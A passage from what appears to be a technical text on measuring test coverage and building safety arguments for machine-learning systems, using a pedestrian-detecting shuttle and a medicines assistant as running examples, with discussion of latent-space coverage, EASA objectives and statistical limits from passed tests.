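Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, leave the tested network out of the calculation. They use a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained on the same pictures as the system under test. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. The space of all such lists is the *latent space*. The method then applies t-way counting to it:

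1. A detector discards test pictures that are unlike the training data.
2. The encoder turns each remaining picture into numbers, and the method drops any dimension that hardly varies.
3. The method divides each remaining dimension into intervals of equal probability.
4. It counts the t-way combinations of intervals in the test set and divides by the number possible, leaving out combinations that are too improbable.

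Dola and colleagues illustrate this with four pictures. Three show simple white shapes on black, and the detector discards the other because it is entirely black. The encoder uses five dimensions, each with four intervals, so there are 20 single values to cover. The three remaining pictures cover 11 of them, or 55%.

Dola and colleagues chose two lists of numbers that together contained all nine missing values. The decoder turned them into two new pictures, which brought coverage to 100%. An engineer can look at such a picture and see what the test set lacks, even if nobody has a word for it. For the simple shapes, the dimensions roughly matched position, size, rotation and shape. For pictures of clothing, the encoders they used in one comparison had no dimensions that people could recognise.

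The measure tends to rise more when new kinds of pictures are added than when more of the same kinds are. In one experiment, a set of pictures with shapes of only two sizes had a 3-way coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 pictures with shapes of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding 221,000 more with the first two sizes raised it to 63.2%. In 585 of all 750 such comparisons, adding the new kind of picture raised coverage more than adding about nine times as many pictures of the old kinds.

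It didn't do best for rotation, because a square turned by 90° looks the same, and the new rotations often added nothing visible. An attribute table would have counted them as new conditions, so the latent space is the more sensible measure here.

For the shuttle, the method has some serious limits:

- *Its coverage domain is the training data.* If the developers collected no pictures at night, a score of 100% needs no night pictures either. The denominator comes from the data boundary, and the declared domain plays no part in it.
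- *The detector can discard the wrong pictures.* The pedestrian in a carnival costume is inside the domain, but a picture of him might never reach the count.
- *The score depends on the encoder.* Different encoders gave different coverage for the same pictures, so a reported percentage has to name the encoder and its version.
- *Small pictures lose small things.* Dola and colleagues shrank their largest photographs to 32 by 32 pixels to save time. A picture from the shuttle has 1,080 rows, so a pedestrian 34 pixels tall would shrink to about one pixel.

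Most of the computing time goes to the detector, which took over two hours for 10,000 pictures of digits, while the rest took a few seconds. A faster detector cut the total time for a set of small colour photographs from about three hours to 15 minutes.

Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) later generated whole test sets from latent combinations, including rare ones. Dola reports in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* that these sets reach 100% coverage, which is expected because the generator uses the same list of combinations as the coverage count. Someone still has to check that the images are realistic and label them.

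### Counting scene graphs

*S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage by counting arrangements of objects. It turns each camera image into a scene graph, the network of objects and relations used earlier to write rules. Images with the same graph belong to the same class, and coverage depends on which classes a dataset contains.

Suppose the shuttle's graphs record each pedestrian's distance (near, middle or far) and direction (left, ahead or right). There are 3 × 3 = 9 possible graphs with one pedestrian, 45 with two and 165 with three. Ten thousand pictures of one pedestrian far ahead all belong to one class. A picture with one pedestrian near on the left and another far on the right has its own class, whereas in the attribute table it counted as two separate combinations.

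The number of possible graphs is unlimited, because a scene can always include one more pedestrian. Engineers therefore have to set a limit, such as three pedestrians within 20 metres, or count only the graphs that a test specification requires.

A missing graph is easy to describe because it reads almost like a sentence, such as "no picture with one person near on the left and another near on the right". None of the other methods for pictures gives such usable instructions. In simulation, Woodlief and colleagues found that their classes separated failure-causing inputs better than existing techniques did. Trials on public datasets showed both promise and shortcomings.

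A graph can contain only what its vocabulary covers, so this method reintroduces a table of conditions in another form. Even with correct labels, the two January pictures would have the same graph, although glare has ruined one of them.

*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds two ways to measure coverage on traffic graphs and applies them to the CARLA simulator and Argoverse 2.0, a set of recorded drives. In *PhysCov*, Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum (2023) use the geometry of the surroundings instead of the objects in them. They combine sensor readings with the vehicle's speed and dynamics to work out which part of the surroundings could affect it, and count the different shapes of that region. A parked van therefore affects the count if it is two metres ahead of the shuttle, but not if it is far beyond the shuttle's reach.

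### Paths through a grammar

Text has no pixels to encode, but testers can count pieces of its structure. The small grammar for the medicines assistant had two forms of question (about one product or two), three takers and three products. That makes eight alternatives, and three questions can use them all:

- "Can I take ibuprofen?"
- "Can my husband take loratadine with warfarin?"
- "Can my four-year-old take ibuprofen?"

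*Grammar-path coverage* is stricter because it counts each path from the top of the grammar down to a word, so "warfarin as the second of two products" is a different path from "warfarin as the only product". The one-product form has 3 + 3 = 6 paths and the two-product form has 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Six well-chosen questions can cover all 15.

A gap in coverage is as easy to understand as the grammar itself. For example, an uncovered path might mean that no test question about two products concerns a husband. But a path follows only one branch at a time, and the danger often comes from a combination of two branches. The six questions can cover every path without combining ibuprofen with warfarin, because the pairs could be loratadine with warfarin, warfarin with loratadine, and ibuprofen with itself. To catch the missing pair, the tester has to count combinations of branches, which is t-way counting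 again.

Questions the grammar doesn't accept, such as "Is ibuprofen OK for me?", don't add to the count, even if they would be useful tests.

### Clusters of sentence embeddings

Sentence embeddings work like the embeddings of pictures and captions, so similar sentences usually end up close together. They need no grammar. The assistant's owner could take 10,000 logged questions, compute their embeddings and let a clustering program sort them into 200 groups. Each test question then belongs to the group with the nearest centre, and

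cluster coverage = (groups with at least one test question) / (all groups).

If the test questions fall into 150 of the 200 groups, coverage is 75%. The owner can find out what an untested group is about by reading some of its logged questions. This works better than looking at an inactive neuron, but it depends on the log, so a subject that no user has raised yet has no group.

The number of groups is as arbitrary as the width of a distance bin. With 10,000 groups, the score would mostly measure the number of test questions.

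The more dangerous weakness is that similarity has little to do with the limits of the domain. Compare these messages:

- "How much ibuprofen can my son take? He's 34."
- "How much ibuprofen can my son take? He's 4."

The two messages share every word except the age, so their embeddings will probably be very close and both will fall in the same group. But the specification only covers patients aged 18 or over, so the first message is inside the domain and the second is outside. If the test set contains only the first, the group counts as covered, but the tests don't show whether the assistant would recommend an adult's dose for a four-year-old. "Is 400 mg of ibuprofen all right for a man of 34?" may fall in a different group, although it is much the same question as the first message.

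The owner can reduce this risk by splitting every group according to the clauses of the specification. Splitting 200 groups into adult and child patients gives up to 400 cells to fill, and "ibuprofen doses, child" would be an empty one. This split again requires a person or a program to read the patient's age.

### Learning a better distance

Another possible remedy is to change how distance is measured. *Metric learning* uses labeled examples to find a transformation that moves examples of different classes apart. If the labels were "inside" and "outside", it might put the two messages about the son in different groups.

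The evidence so far comes from tables of numbers. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* used six small public datasets, such as measurements of wines and rice grains. It transformed each table with three metric-learning methods, divided every resulting dimension into five bins, and trained simple classifiers. It then split the test examples into those a classifier got right and those it got wrong, and calculated the share of training combinations missing from each group. A larger difference between the two shares was supposed to mean that coverage anticipates errors better.

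Six datasets and three combination sizes (two, three and four values) gave 18 cases. The best of the three transformations gave a larger difference than the original data in ten cases, about the same in five and a smaller one in three, all from the rice data.

There are good reasons to doubt that this measures anticipation. The transformations used all the available data, including the test examples and their correct classes, which an engineer wouldn't have before testing. Picking the best of three methods in each case also favours metric learning.

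The unequal sizes of the groups are a bigger problem. The wine data have 178 examples, so a test set has about 36, and a classifier with 85% accuracy gets about 31 right and five wrong. Each wine has 13 features and therefore 78 pairs of values. Five wines can contain at most 5 × 78 = 390 of the 1,950 possible pairs, while 31 wines could in principle contain them all. The smaller group will therefore usually lack more of the training pairs, even if the errors are random. The difference also grew with the classifiers' accuracy, as expected if group size caused it, because more accurate classifiers make fewer errors.

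Metric learning also makes gaps harder to explain. A missing pair in the original table might be "high alcohol and low acidity". After the transformation, each dimension mixes many features, so a missing pair can't be described this way.

### Topic trees

A *topic tree* starts from the subject and divides it into smaller topics. A pharmacist, or a language model reading the leaflets, might begin like this for the assistant:

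```
dose
  adults under 75
  adults of 75 and over
combining products
  two painkillers
  a painkiller and alcohol
side effects
  drowsiness
  stomach pain
```

Coverage is the share of the lowest branches that contain enough test questions. If the tests have enough questions about doses for younger adults, pairs of painkillers and drowsiness, but cover none of the other three branches, coverage is 3/6, or 50%. The uncovered branches are already named, so a tester can start writing the missing questions, such as those about alcohol.

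EvalTree builds its tree from existing test questions, so any test set would cover 100% of the tree built from it. To measure coverage, the owner needs a tree built from another source, such as the leaflets, the pharmacist's experience or a separate log.

Topics are also coarse. Both questions about the son belong under "dose", and a tree for adult patients has no branch for a four-year-old. The tester has to add branches for questions the assistant should turn away, or the tests will cover only questions it should answer. Some messages also belong under several topics. The man who asks about ibuprofen for his back and about his warfarin raises two, and counting his message only under back pain would hide the more important one.

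### Coverage and faults at the same test-set size

A larger test set usually covers more and reveals more faults, so coverage and the number of faults found rise together even if coverage is useless as a guide. Coverage is worth calculating only if test sets with higher coverage reveal more faults than others of the same size.

The size of the test set strongly affects latent-space coverage. For handwritten digits, one of the encoders in *Input Distribution Coverage* has six dimensions with 20 intervals each, which gives 160,000 possible triples. Each picture covers 20 of them, so 1,000 pictures can cover at most 12.5%.

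Dola and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of pictures that a network gets wrong. They calculated these correlations on sequences of 20 test sets, each containing the previous one plus new pictures, so neither coverage nor the number of errors could fall within a sequence. The number of pictures in each test set would correlate with the errors just as well, so we learn almost nothing about coverage from this result.

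Their comparison with *mutation testing* has a milder version of the same problem. Mutation testing alters a network and checks whether the test set distinguishes the altered versions from the original. A set with only the left-leaning digits had a mutation score of 100%, the same as the full set, while latent-space coverage fell from 59% to 36%. Mutation testing evidently did not detect the missing variety, but the left-leaning set was also smaller, which must explain some of the fall in coverage.

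Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use a better definition of a fault, which treats 40 pedestrians missed by a detector for the same reason as one fault. They group a network's wrong predictions by visual similarity, treat each group as one fault, and count a fault as found if the test set contains at least one picture from its group. Then they draw many subsets of the training data, fit a curve on these that predicts the share of faults found from the coverage score, and apply the curve to new test sets.

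The predictions followed the actual shares closely for latent-space coverage and one kind of surprise coverage, with an R² of at least 0.90 (1 is a perfect fit), but the typical error was still 17 or 18 percentage points. Predictions from mutation scores were more accurate, with an average error of 9 points. The shape of the curve varied widely between networks, so an engineer can't take a threshold from another system. Tests with 60% coverage may find most of the faults in one network and few in another.

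These subsets also differ in size. Suppose each fault affects 1% of pictures. A random set of 50 pictures then has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39% chance of revealing a given fault, and a set of 300 has a 95% chance. The number of pictures alone could therefore predict the share of faults found quite well, and coverage is useful only if it predicts that share better. Grouping faults by visual similarity may also favour measures of visual variety, since a more varied set will tend to reveal faults from more groups.

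Hildebrandt and colleagues report that their physical coverage measure correlates highly with the number of crashes found in driving simulations. In *Towards Reliable AI*, Neelofar and Aleti (2023) found that their measures of a test suite's diversity and coverage correlate strongly with the number of bugs. They also plot the suite on a two-dimensional map so that testers can see which areas are thinly covered. Crashes and bugs in a running system are more convincing outcomes than misread digits, but longer suites also produce more of them, so a correlation alone doesn't show that better coverage reveals more faults.

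Wan and Wang's experiment on questions about pictures is still the clearest comparison of test sets at a fixed size. Sets that covered all pairs of changes beat random sets but did worse than sets built from other models' failures. The experiment used a short table of known changes, so it doesn't show that clusters, topic trees or latent spaces would do as well. Dola and colleagues list text among the kinds of data on which others should repeat their study.

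The assistant's owner could run such a comparison by drawing two groups of question sets from 5,000 questions with checked answers. One group would have 100 random sets of 300 questions, and the other would have 100 sets of 300 chosen to cover as many clusters or topics as possible. The owner would then count the different faults each set reveals. Correlating coverage with faults among the random sets alone would be a weak test, because random sets of equal size tend to have nearly the same coverage. If the chosen sets reveal no more faults than the random ones, the owner can stop calculating coverage and use the time to write questions about children's doses.

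## From coverage figures to a safety claim

Suppose the shuttle's engineers have a test picture for each of the 96 combinations in its domain, and the detector has found the pedestrian in every one. Their coverage score is 100%, but the town buying the shuttle wants to know whether the detector will find people on its streets.

### What the European aviation regulator asks for

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA sets objectives for companies that want approval for a learned component. It adds "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways of meeting an objective that it expects to accept. These objectives concern coverage:

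| Objective | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | Set requirements for the data, including completeness and representativeness |
| DA-07 | Have experts review the domain's parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other |
| DM-07 | Check the data against the requirements |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the domain is appropriate and that the test data cover all of it |
| LM-12 | Check that the model stays stable throughout the domain when inputs fluctuate, for example through sensor noise |
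| LM-13 | Test the model in adverse conditions and on out-of-distribution inputs |
| LM-16 | Confirm that the tests of the trained model are complete |
| IMP-12 | Do the same for the component that contains the model |

To check completeness, one example EASA gives is to divide the input space into boxes and count the data points in each. It also suggests reducing the data to two or three dimensions, plotting it and looking for empty spaces, although the plot can hide gaps that involve other dimensions. To check representativeness, it lists standard tests such as chi-squared, but warns that they may not be thorough enough for images, because nobody can list every possible background.

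EASA sets no minimum score. DM-08 calls for coverage "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", and LM-16 for an evaluation "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". By pairs of parameters, EASA presumably means pairs of their values, since any single picture has a value for each of the shuttle's five attributes and so already covers all ten pairs of attributes. Stefani and colleagues read LM-16 this way in their work on representativeness, but their VerticalCAS study requires every full combination of values, because they think EASA's wording on completeness implies an exhaustive guarantee. For the shuttle, covering every pair of values takes 10 pictures, and covering every full combination takes 96.

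*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) confirms that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting these objectives, so a company has to propose and defend its own level of coverage.

### What ForMuLA tried

EASA and Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, tried out some of these ideas in a joint April 2023 report, ForMuLA. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, their test case was a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance.

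ForMuLA proposes checking completeness by dividing the domain into subspaces and making sure that each contains enough examples. Stefani and colleagues point out that the report's demonstration uses only two attributes, the mission pattern and the operating environment, and relies on visual inspection. An empty cell is easy to spot in a chart of missions against environments, but nobody can inspect a chart with ten attributes. The report also doesn't specify how small the subspaces should be.

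To check whether its data were representative, the ForMuLA project compared the durations of different phases of flight with bell curves, using chi-squared and three other tests. Stefani and colleagues report that a test could reject data that looked like a good match, and that a different significance level could reverse the result. Small or empty bins made the tests less reliable. ForMuLA's problem was limited data, unlike the collision-avoidance study, which had too many rows for the test.

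The project also used *formal methods*, which prove mathematically that a property holds for a whole set of inputs. The bearing network is now a benchmark for such tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists two of the network's properties, robustness and monotonicity, as local, meaning that each proof applies only around a given point. Monotonicity requires, for example, that more wear never lengthen the estimated life. The monotonicity checks shift the input by 5% to 20%. EASA says the tools need further development before they can handle larger models.

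In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk for Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) suggested starting with systems that have a few numerical inputs with known limits. Engineers can cover some of those domains at high resolution. He explicitly excluded images, so the shuttle's detector would not qualify.

### Newer proposals, and text

EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). According to EASA's summary, the proposal responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the European Union's AI Act. EASA has also put out a third issue of the concept paper for comment, which it says adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still called that issue "proposed", so the wording of the objectives may change.

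Issue 02 lists text and audio among the kinds of data a company may collect, and EASA chose air traffic control transcription as one of the test cases for its MLEAP research. However, Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the 2025 proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for a later extension. The rules would therefore not cover a language model that answered pilots' questions until that extension.

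The owner of the medicines assistant could borrow the objectives from aviation. Counting boxes would work for the fields of the assistant's form, and for the messages once someone has tagged them.

### An argument in five premises

To get from a coverage score to a claim about safety, the engineers need at least these premises:

1. The specification names every condition that matters.
2. The tags on the test data are correct.
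3. The system behaves alike on all inputs within a bin (here, a full combination of values).
4. The testers judge each result correctly.
5. In use, the system stays inside its domain.

Suppose all five hold and every bin contains a passed test. By premise 5, any pedestrian the shuttle meets belongs to one of the 96 bins. Premises 2 and 4 ensure that the detector really was tested in that bin and passed. Premise 3 extends the pass to the new pedestrian, and premise 1 ensures that no unlisted condition can change the result. So the detector will find every pedestrian the shuttle meets.

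The argument is valid, but nobody would believe this conclusion about a camera, so at least one premise must be false. Premise 3 is the most obvious candidate, and a statistical version of it leads to a more believable conclusion.

Pairwise coverage isn't enough for this argument. If the engineers use only the ten pictures that cover every pair, 86 bins have no test. They would then need a sixth premise, that no failure depends on more than two conditions, but pairwise tests missed many failures in the experiments with vision-language models.

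### Conditions nobody listed

A coverage score measures completeness only relative to the taxonomy, so it can't be used to detect a condition the taxonomy omits. For example, a 30-year-old woman who is seven months pregnant might ask the medicines assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for backache. Doctors advise against ibuprofen in late pregnancy, but her question can satisfy every clause of the specification, since none mentions pregnancy. A test set can therefore fill every bin without including any pregnant patients.

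The first remedy is expert review, as in DA-07. A pharmacist would probably have thought of pregnancy. For conditions that experts miss, *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020) recommends looking for patterns in failures. If a car keeps failing to recognise people, its ODD may be missing a new style of clothing. Groups of 10 or 20 runners in formation near a military base could cause similar failures.

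The same article suggests that an incomplete description may be acceptable if the system can always detect when it is outside the domain. The assistant can't do that here unless the woman mentions her pregnancy, so the form should include a question about it.

A failure rate measured on a random sample of real questions includes bad advice to pregnant users even if nobody tagged those cases, but it remains valid only while the share of pregnant users stays the same.

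### Wrong tags

Suppose a recogniser reads each of the shuttle's five attributes correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. All five tags are then right for 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of pictures. If the tags place one picture in each of the 96 bins, about 22 pictures are in the wrong bin, but the report still shows 100% coverage.

Tagging errors will probably correlate with the detector's weaknesses. Rain on the lens at dusk can make it hard to judge the rain and to see a pedestrian, so the most difficult bins are likely to have the least reliable tags.

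Engineers can avoid much of this by staging tests. For example, they can photograph a colleague in a grey coat on a rainy evening and take the distance and rainfall tags from a tape measure and a rain gauge. Staged pictures won't show conditions in their natural proportions, but premise 2 doesn't require that. For logged pictures, people can check a few from each bin, starting with bins that contain only one picture.

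### Why a passed test can miss a fault

Premise 3 fails in ordinary software too. Stefani and colleagues cite a model by Voas, in which a test reveals a fault only if three things happen:

- *Execution:* the test runs the faulty part of the program.
- *Infection:* the fault makes some value inside the program wrong.
- *Propagation:* the wrong value changes an output that somebody can observe.

Suppose the shuttle brakes when a pedestrian is within its braking distance. To get this distance in metres, the program should divide the speed in km/h by ten and *square* the result, but it *doubles* the result by mistake.

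| Test | Correct distance | Program's distance | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian | – | – | The faulty line doesn't run |
| 20 km/h, pedestrian at 30 m | 4 m | 4 m | The line runs, but the value is right |
| 25 km/h, pedestrian at 30 m | 6.25 m | 5 m | The value is wrong, but the shuttle rightly drives on |
| 25 km/h, pedestrian at 6 m | 6.25 m | 5 m | The shuttle should brake and doesn't |

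A test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty line, the line produces a wrong value, and that value changes the output. If half of all tests in a region run the line, a fifth of those produce a wrong value, and a tenth of those change the output, a random test has a 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1% chance of revealing the fault. Covering a bin satisfies only the first condition, as Stefani and colleagues point out.

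The model fits neural networks less well, because almost every image runs the whole network and there is no list of correct internal values to compare against. But an error can still fail to propagate. For example, the detector may miss a pedestrian in one frame while the tracking software fills in her position from the frame before, so testers who check only whether the car brakes would record a pass.

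### What a run of passes allows one to say

The engineers can replace premise 3 with a measured limit on the failure rate in each bin. Let p be the probability that the detector fails on a random input from the bin. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

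p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests, all passed | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | useless |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

With one passed test in each bin, the shuttle's engineers can say only that the detector misses fewer than 95% of the pedestrians in any given bin. Together, the 96 passes limit the *average* miss rate over the bins to about 3%. The detector could still miss half the pedestrians in four of the bins, because it would then pass all four tests by luck one time in 16.

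Showing with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 1% in a single bin takes 299 tests without a miss, or 28,704 for all 96 bins. These tests don't give 95% confidence that all 96 limits hold at once, because a detector that missed exactly 1% everywhere would pass all 299 tests in about five of the bins by chance. For that, the engineers can divide the accepted 5% chance of error by 96, which raises the requirement to 753 passes per bin and 72,288 in total.

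Those numbers assume that the detector never fails a test. With one failure, the limit rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n.

The tests also have to be independent and typical of the bin. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contains 300 frames, but if they all show the same pedestrian, they are closer to one test than to 300. Tests on frames from a single street put an upper bound on the failure rate for that street only.

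Formal methods could in principle cover a whole bin without sampling. Cofer describes an analysis, using a tool called Marabou, which found that a Boeing collision-avoidance network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction but did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. That network works with the positions and movements of aircraft, whereas the shuttle's bins have no definition in pixels, so a proof for the shuttle could cover only small changes around particular pictures.

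### Judging the results

Suppose the owner of the medicines assistant runs 300 questions about combining medicines and has a language model judge the answers. One answer explains at length that ibuprofen and warfarin can cause bleeding, then adds that a single tablet is fine. The judge marks the answer correct because it contains the warning.

If the judge catches only a share s of the wrong answers, the failure rate it observes is s × p. After n passes, the upper limit on the true rate is therefore about

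3 / (s × n).

A judge that catches half the errors doubles the limit for 300 questions, from 1% to 2%.

The owner can estimate s by planting wrong answers and counting how many the judge catches. If it catches 80 of 100, s is about 0.8. But planted errors may be cruder than real ones, so pharmacists should also review a random sample of the answers that passed, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Correct answers the judge rejects are less of a problem, because a person can check the few rejections.

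### Leaving the domain

*Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* gives the example of a car designed for the dry weather of Las Vegas, where it occasionally snows. When it snows, the car leaves its domain without making an error, and it then matters whether the car detects the change.

The effect can be larger than everything that happens inside the domain. Suppose the shuttle's engineers have shown, with thousands of tests, that its detector misses at most 0.1% of pedestrians inside the domain. If 1% of encounters take place outside, the shuttle fails to notice half of those, and the detector misses 30% of the pedestrians in them, this adds

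1% × 50% × 30% = 0.15%

to the overall miss rate. More tests inside the domain would do nothing about it.

Premise 5 doesn't have to be literally true if the shuttle recognises when it has left its domain and stops safely. The engineers then need evidence that the monitor and the stop work, as well as the detector. The share of exits that the monitor catches is hard to measure because unnoticed exits leave no record. The article suggests looking for missed exits when investigating incidents. Staged exits, such as driving the shuttle on a closed track at night under sprinklers, would provide some evidence before anyone gets hurt.

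### Evidence to renew after a change

Each piece of evidence depends on a particular model, sensor and group of users. When one of them changes, some of the evidence survives:

| Change | Renew | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Test results; monitors that use the model's confidence or internal features | The specification, tags and record of use; the test data, if nobody used them to build the new version |
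| New camera | Test pictures and results; limits on image quality; recognisers and monitors that read the image | The list of combinations to test; records of weather and traffic |
| New users or a new town | The proportions of conditions in use; the search for missing conditions; the recogniser's error rates | Results for a bin, if the new inputs in it resemble the old ones |

EASA warns that correcting the data or the training after a poor test result may invalidate the test set, so the company may need a new one. If an assistant uses a supplier's model, its owner also has to know when the supplier changes the model, since a new version can invalidate earlier test results even if the owner has changed nothing.

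Before switching to a new camera, the engineers could mount the old and new cameras side by side for a few weeks and compare the detector's results on paired pictures of the same pedestrian. They should then collect new test pictures first for the bins covering the conditions where the results differ.

EASA distinguishes four kinds of change to an approved model. A new computing platform requires no new data, but the company has to test the model again on that platform. A new version of the development software also requires no new data, but the company has to repeat the checks on training and on the trained model. If the model will be used for a different function, the company has to revisit almost everything. For a new location, such as another airport, it has to collect data for the changed limits of the domain and repeat most of the tests. DM-08 applies in all four cases. EASA's table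 has no row for LM-16 or IMP-12, so it doesn't show when a company must check the coverage of pairs again.

EASA expects a new location to change the limits of the domain but not to add parameters. That may be too optimistic when the users change as well. Suppose 1% of the medicines assistant's users are pregnant, and it gives half of them dangerous advice. Its failure rate from this fault is 0.5%, so it has a 22% chance of passing 300 random tests. Then a maternity clinic puts the assistant on its website, where 60% of users are pregnant. The failure rate rises to 30%, although the model and the written domain are the same.
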